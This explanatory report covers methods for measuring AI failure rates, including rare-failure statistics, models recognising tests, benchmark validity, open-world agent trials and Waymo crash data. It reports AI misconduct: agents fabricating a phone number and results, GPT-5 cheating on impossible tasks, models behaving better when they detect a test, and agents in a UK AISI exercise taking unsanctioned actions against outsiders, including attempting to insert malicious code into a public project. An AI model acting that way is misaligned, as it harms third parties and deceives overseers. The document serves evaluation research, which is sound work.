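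### How many trials a rare failure needs

The previous section noted that a system with no failures in 100 trials could still have a failure rate of about 3%. That figure comes from a simple rule. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

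When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure.

To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials, so the tester would need about 470,000 trials in total. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would still fail about ten times a day. Demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours of testing without such an error.

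The rule assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each, which makes 130 runs for each model. If none of them had ended in a severe violation, the rule would give a bound of 2.3%. But if the task alone determined whether a violation occurred, the repeats would add nothing, and the bound based on 26 tasks would be about 11%. A common correction for cases in between is

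$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With a correlation of 0.5, the 130 runs are worth about 43, and the bound is about 7%.

The rule also counts all failures equally. Suppose 10,000 trials produce no catastrophic errors and 100 minor ones that cost $10 each, or $0.10 per trial. The bound on catastrophic errors is 3 in 10,000, so if one would cost $1 million, they could add as much as $300 per trial to the expected cost. Nearly all the uncertainty about cost therefore comes from a type of failure that never occurred in the test.

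Estimates of severity are very rough. For example, Yu and colleagues calculated what a 0.6% failure rate on copyright-related attacks might cost a medium-sized service. They multiplied that rate by the share of requests that are attacks, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of requests per year and the typical damages. The result was around $10,000 a year, but higher damages or a larger service could make it 100 to 1,000 times as much.

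### Forecasting failures that a test has not produced

A tester can get more information from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will almost certainly pass a single trial, but it is much more dangerous than one with a probability of 1 in a billion. If a model answers $n$ queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

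$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Most of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate the upper end of the distribution. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. They convert it to a score and assume that the score lies on a straight line for large $n$:

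$$\psi(n) = -\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big), \qquad \log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. On the fitted line, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A behaviour that the test had almost no chance of producing would then be quite likely in a large deployment.

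Jones and colleagues tested this with generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

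A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was about 50-fold. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because calculating that takes much less computation than sampling many replies. In a smaller experiment that did sample replies, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

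The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it accounts for a deployment having more queries than the test but not for it having a different mix of them. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies would break that assumption. The largest deployments in the experiments were simulated and had up to 500,000 queries, far fewer than a popular service receives.

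### Tuning to a known test

Developers who can see a test's results will use them to choose between versions of a model, and this alone raises the chosen version's score. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that would each get 50% in use, and tests each one on 100 questions of the same kind. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points, so the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. That version will still average 50% on new questions.

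Training directly on the test's subject can have a larger effect. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed cover risks their builders defined in advance, with fixed ways of triggering them. A developer can train a model to refuse those triggers without making it safer against others.

Tuning to a test set does not always distort results much, and the ImageNet-V2 results showed little sign of such distortion. The most direct way to check for it is to use a new set of questions, collected in the same way, only once. After developers have seen the results, they can start tuning to that set too.

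### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. It could follow the rules more carefully, or break them because it treats the situation as a simulation in which nobody gets hurt. Testers therefore have to find out whether models can recognise tests and whether doing so changes their behaviour.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests. The researchers gave 12 models 746 conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each family of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. The exact ranking is less certain, because the results also depended on which questions the researchers asked and which model had written the replies in the real conversations.

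Open models seem to be weaker at recognizing when they are being tested. Of the 37 that Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Much of the models' success came from the format of the questions. On prompts where a test-like format no longer indicated a test, the best AUROC fell to 0.62 and several models dropped to chance.

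A model can recognise a test from its format. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often cited obvious signs, such as exam-style wording, in its reasoning. Two of the groups were private, so a model can recognise test questions even when they have been kept secret.

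Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

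Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests and varied how the prompts described the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. The drop with a grader fits the worry that models behave better in tests, but that worry doesn't explain the slightly larger drop when the situation was described as real. These results also may not apply to models that work out for themselves that they are being graded.

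If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more trials will not correct the error. Suppose a model normally breaks a rule in 2% of cases, but in only 0.5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of test cases and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, it will break the rule in 0.65% of test cases and about 1.9% of real ones. A test with 300,000 trials would still put the rate at about 0.65%.

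More realistic tests partly solve this problem. In Williams and colleagues' replays of real conversations, GPT-5.2 suspected a test in 5.1% of cases, almost the same share as in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because their actions change files and other systems, so the researchers used a second model to simulate the results of each action. When the simulator had access to the original files and past results, another model could distinguish simulated sessions from real ones no better than chance.

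Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting a test's results with a measure of how recognisable it is as a test. A low figure would be reassuring if a model that cannot identify a test when asked is also unlikely to do so unprompted. The model would have to answer honestly, which they did not test. Researchers can instead look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier detected such signs in all six models examined. However, outside testers rarely have access to the activations of commercial models.

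### Whether the score measures safety

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as a proxy of a proxy. Test builders first replace "safety" with a set of prompts, then reduce the model's behaviour on those prompts to a number such as the refusal rate. Each step can lose part of what "safety" means. For example, halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to its users.

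A review of 210 benchmarks gives an idea of what safety scores leave out. The reviewers sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as signs of trends.

| Feature | Share or number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Cover only risks defined in advance | 81% |
| Rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates | 79% |
| Use only single exchanges with the model | 68% |
| State which risks they leave out | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 of 210 |
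| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 of 210 |

Only five benchmarks dealt with problems that are well known from other research but rarely treated as safety risks, such as distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection. A model could therefore do well on most safety benchmarks without being tested in unfamiliar conditions.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose AI. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. It adds that such testing has become harder as more models distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

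Yu and colleagues propose that builders define the harm they are measuring, list what the test leaves out, and sample from real conversations. They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That advice is reasonable for a test of ordinary requests that leaves out many kinds of failure. But a test made of attacks may well have a higher failure rate than ordinary use, so calling that rate a lower bound would be wrong.

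Their own trial benchmark shows how much the choice of construct matters. It tests replies to American teenagers who describe mental-health problems, and combines the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each service. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because ChatGPT was assumed to have 59% of the users and Claude 3%. The burden estimate helps a health agency decide where to act first, while the equal failure rates are more useful to a parent choosing between the two services.

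### Why imperfect tests are still useful

A test that gives the wrong failure rate can still rank systems correctly if its faults affect them all equally. For example, classifiers scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test, but their ranking stayed mostly the same.

The faults do not always affect systems equally. If one model breaks a rule in 2% of real cases and another in 3%, but only the second recognises tests and behaves better in them, the second may get the better test score. OpenAI's adversarial prompts predicted the direction of change in only seven of 13 comparisons, so testers cannot assume that a ranking will carry over. Replays of WildChat conversations correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two GPT-5 models would do better, which is better than chance but still often wrong.

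Controlled tests can also create situations that are too rare to wait for. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. If testers know what triggers it, they can produce the trigger in every trial. Williams and colleagues therefore say traditional tests are still crucial for finding rare, severe failures, though they want replays to replace them for estimating ordinary failure rates.

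When testers want to find the cause of a failure, control is often more important than realism, because it lets them change one condition and keep the rest the same. In Zhong and colleagues' tests with impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated much less often once it could flag a task for a person. This result doesn't show how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary programming work, but it gives developers good reason to add the same option and measure its effect in use.

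## What tests in real settings add

An agent that publishes an iPhone app has to deal with Apple's forms and reviewers and wait several days. A benchmark can imitate some of these obstacles, but testing an agent against the real ones requires using the real App Store. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this kind of test an open-world evaluation, meaning a long, messy, real task that people judge by studying a few runs closely.

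### What counts as an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues describe five dimensions that distinguish these evaluations from ordinary benchmarks.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, closed off from real services | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many dependent steps |
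| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested |
| Method of evaluation | One score over many runs | Close reading of the logs, which record what the agent did |

Kapoor and colleagues don't use any single dimension to decide which tests to include. They include an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people judged by its details. They exclude Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, which was a real deployment, because its main purpose was to fix the browser.

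The stated aim is to find the most that agents can do, to give companies and governments early warning of abilities that may soon be common. Testers therefore give the agent a generous budget and help it past incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. This makes the result a poor estimate of how often the agent fails. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%, so the agent could still fail nine times in ten.

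Kapoor and colleagues accept this limit, and add that a few runs are not enough to rank models, because one model's results may vary more between runs than results differ between models. For studying failures, these trials are useful mostly for their logs, because a long real task puts the agent in situations that nobody thought to write into a test.

### Publishing an app

CRUX is Kapoor and colleagues' project for running such trials regularly. In the first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code and Apple's developer service. In about 45 minutes, it built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

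People stepped in five times during the trial. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules or to a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent already had the login details but had lost track of where to find them. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

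A pass-or-fail score would have recorded only that Apple published the app. When a form required a telephone number, the agent invented one, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs. This was a silent failure in an otherwise successful run. The agent had asked for help with the missing login details, so it is hard to predict whether it will ask for missing information or make it up.

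The researchers suspect that the test's own rules encouraged the agent to invent the number, because they had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. Right-or-wrong grading similarly gives a language model a reason to guess. Kapoor and colleagues argue that telling an agent about a test does little harm when the aim is to measure ability, since a success still shows that the agent can do the task. Telling the agent matters more when the aim is to learn how it fails.

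The logs also showed that, partway through the wait, the agent unexpectedly began handing the status checks to subagents (further copies of a model that work on parts of the task) and keeping shorter notes, without being prompted. Its running cost then fell from $35 an hour to $3. The app had faults that Apple's reviewers let through, including a sound switch that does nothing.

### A longer trial and the cost of reading it

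CRUX planned a new experiment every one to two months, according to Princeton University. In August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues published a much harder experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' findings were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised them or looked them up. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

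The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had done the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented computers. But they failed to judge which experiments were worth running and when to give up on an idea.

Each agent could send its drafts to a separate model for review, and over fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

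Reasoning models showed a similar gap in abstention tests, where they may notice that a question lacks a detail but answer it anyway. But the reviewing model's verdicts on two bad papers don't show that it reviews well, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The task also required a paper, so the agents had no option to report that they had failed.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. Most of them recurred. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for writing.

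The logs recorded five cases in which subagents invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each error before it reached a finished paper. A test that graded only the final paper would have missed both the errors and the main agent's checks.

Reading logs at this level of detail is slow. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reading them, examines one run from this trial that produced 13 million tokens, 89% of them from subagents. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read it all. Testers therefore rely partly on software to find the interesting passages, and may miss some.

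Researchers also have to interpret what they find. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or were stuck on their first idea. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon reach runaway self-improvement, which could affect the failures they notice. Publishing the logs lets others check their interpretation, but the team could publish full logs for only one of the two questions because the paper for the other was still private.

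### When a live test reaches outsiders

An agent with access to real services can also affect people outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described such a case in its August 2026 *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

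In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

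| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are poor estimates of how either model would behave elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that no permitted solution existed, though agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were sound. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

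The runs showed that the behaviour can happen and persist. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. A sandbox might have produced similar actions, but sceptics could have replied that the agent knew no real people were involved. The live runs only partly address that objection, because AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agents thought the situation was fictional.

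Outsiders bore the risk of obtaining this evidence, and the project's maintainers had not agreed to take part in a test. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July before AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. Kapoor and colleagues had recommended one in May, partly because agents in another open-ended project had tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

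AISI now plans to add live monitoring, require a specific reason for granting internet access, and check that each task has a permitted solution. Once testers know what to look for, they can also move much of the work back into a simulation, where a failure affects no one outside the test.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues describe replaying ChatGPT conversations with a new model, which falls between laboratory testing and full release. Users never receive the new model's replies, so the main risk to other people is to their privacy.

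Each replay stops after one reply. If a dog's owner asks for a dose and the new model asks for the dog's weight, the tester never learns whether the model would have calculated the dose correctly. The old model also wrote the earlier replies, so the new one continues a conversation that might have gone differently if it had written them.

An error rate per reply can also seem lower than the rate users experience. If a model makes errors in 1% of its replies and the errors are independent, about 10% of ten-reply conversations contain an error. The share could be higher if one mistake makes the next more likely, but tests of single replies cannot detect this effect.

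### Counting driverless-car crashes

After release, developers can record failures as they happen. Driverless cars are a well-developed example because US companies must report crashes to the federal government and the cars can be compared with human drivers.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has driven more driverless miles than any other company that publishes its mileage. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives its figures through June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles in five US cities. *Data*, a Tucson.com news report, gives figures for Phoenix alone through December 2025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the main rates from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund.

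| Figures | Miles without a driver | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, five cities | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, Phoenix | 68.6 million | Any injury | 0.58 | 1.98 | −71% |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Serious enough for a police report | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Waymo column is fairly easy to compile. The human column takes much more work, and several choices affect how fair it is.

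Waymo must report any physical contact, while human drivers often don't report a scrape. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 such Waymo reports in six months. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers therefore reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged that only 22% would have warranted a police report. Counting all 736 would have made the total more than four times as high.

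Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for crashes that never reach the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives this correction as 32%. Without it, the human rate would be between 2.6 and 2.9 per million miles, depending on how Waymo applies the percentage. Waymo's rate would still be 74% to 77% lower, so the correction accounts for only part of the reported advantage.

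Location also affects the comparison, because the human injury rate in Phoenix is about half the five-city figure. Waymo's Phoenix cars have 71% fewer injury crashes than Phoenix drivers, but comparing them with the five-city human average would raise that figure to 85%. Waymo also limits its comparison to surface streets so that motorway miles don't distort the human rate.

Empty cars make Waymo's injury rate harder to compare with the human rate, because a crash in one cannot injure an occupant, while a human-driven car always contains at least a driver. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If half the miles were empty in all five cities, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, roughly a third of the human rate.

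Critics cited by Infobae object that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against human-driven traffic that includes old cars and distracted drivers. In their view, much of the gain may come from automatic emergency braking. A city deciding whether to allow driverless cars can reasonably compare them with its current traffic, but the published rates don't show whether the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car.

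### What the crash rates leave out

Even 271 million miles is a small sample for measuring the most serious crashes. Clubic reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a fall of 95%. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. With so few crashes, random variation leaves a range of about 85% to 99% for the true reduction, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

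Averages can also hide weak spots. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', according to Clubic. Phil Koopman, a car-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said combined safety figures can understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports.

Local crash records can miss faults. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data contained no Waymo incident at a motorway construction site in Phoenix.

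Field data are realistic only for the conditions in which the system has already operated. Waymo plans to reach Toronto in 2028, but its figures come from five cities, the coldest of which is probably Atlanta, so they provide little evidence about driving in a Canadian winter. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the cars safer than human drivers at a limited scale, but Infobae quotes his warning that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

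### Choosing between the methods

| | Controlled benchmark | Replayed conversations | Live trial | Field data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low to moderate, since the builder chooses the conditions | High for single replies, lower for whole conversations | High, although testers may help the agent | Highest, but only for conditions already met |
| Repeatability | High | High for anyone with access to the conversations | Low, because websites and people change | Very low, since nobody can rerun the same traffic |
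| Sample size | Dozens to thousands of cases | Up to millions of replies | Usually one to a few runs | Hundreds of millions of miles for cars |
| Cost | Low per case once someone has built the test | Moderate, plus the cost of protecting private data | About $1,000 for the app and up to $3,000 in model use for each research run, plus expert time | Low per mile, but someone must first deploy the system |
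| Risk to third parties | Very low if the sandbox holds | Mainly loss of privacy | Real, as AISI's runs showed | Highest, because the public is exposed to every failure |

When one kind of test reveals a failure, another can measure how common it is. CRUX's single run showed that an agent may invent a telephone number, but not how often. A tester could now write 300 forms that each ask for one detail the agent lacks, run them in a sandbox, and count how often it makes up an entry. If it never did, the 3/*n* rule would put its rate on such forms below about 1%. A company that used the agent would still need to check a sample of its real submissions, because real forms will ask for things the tester did not think of.
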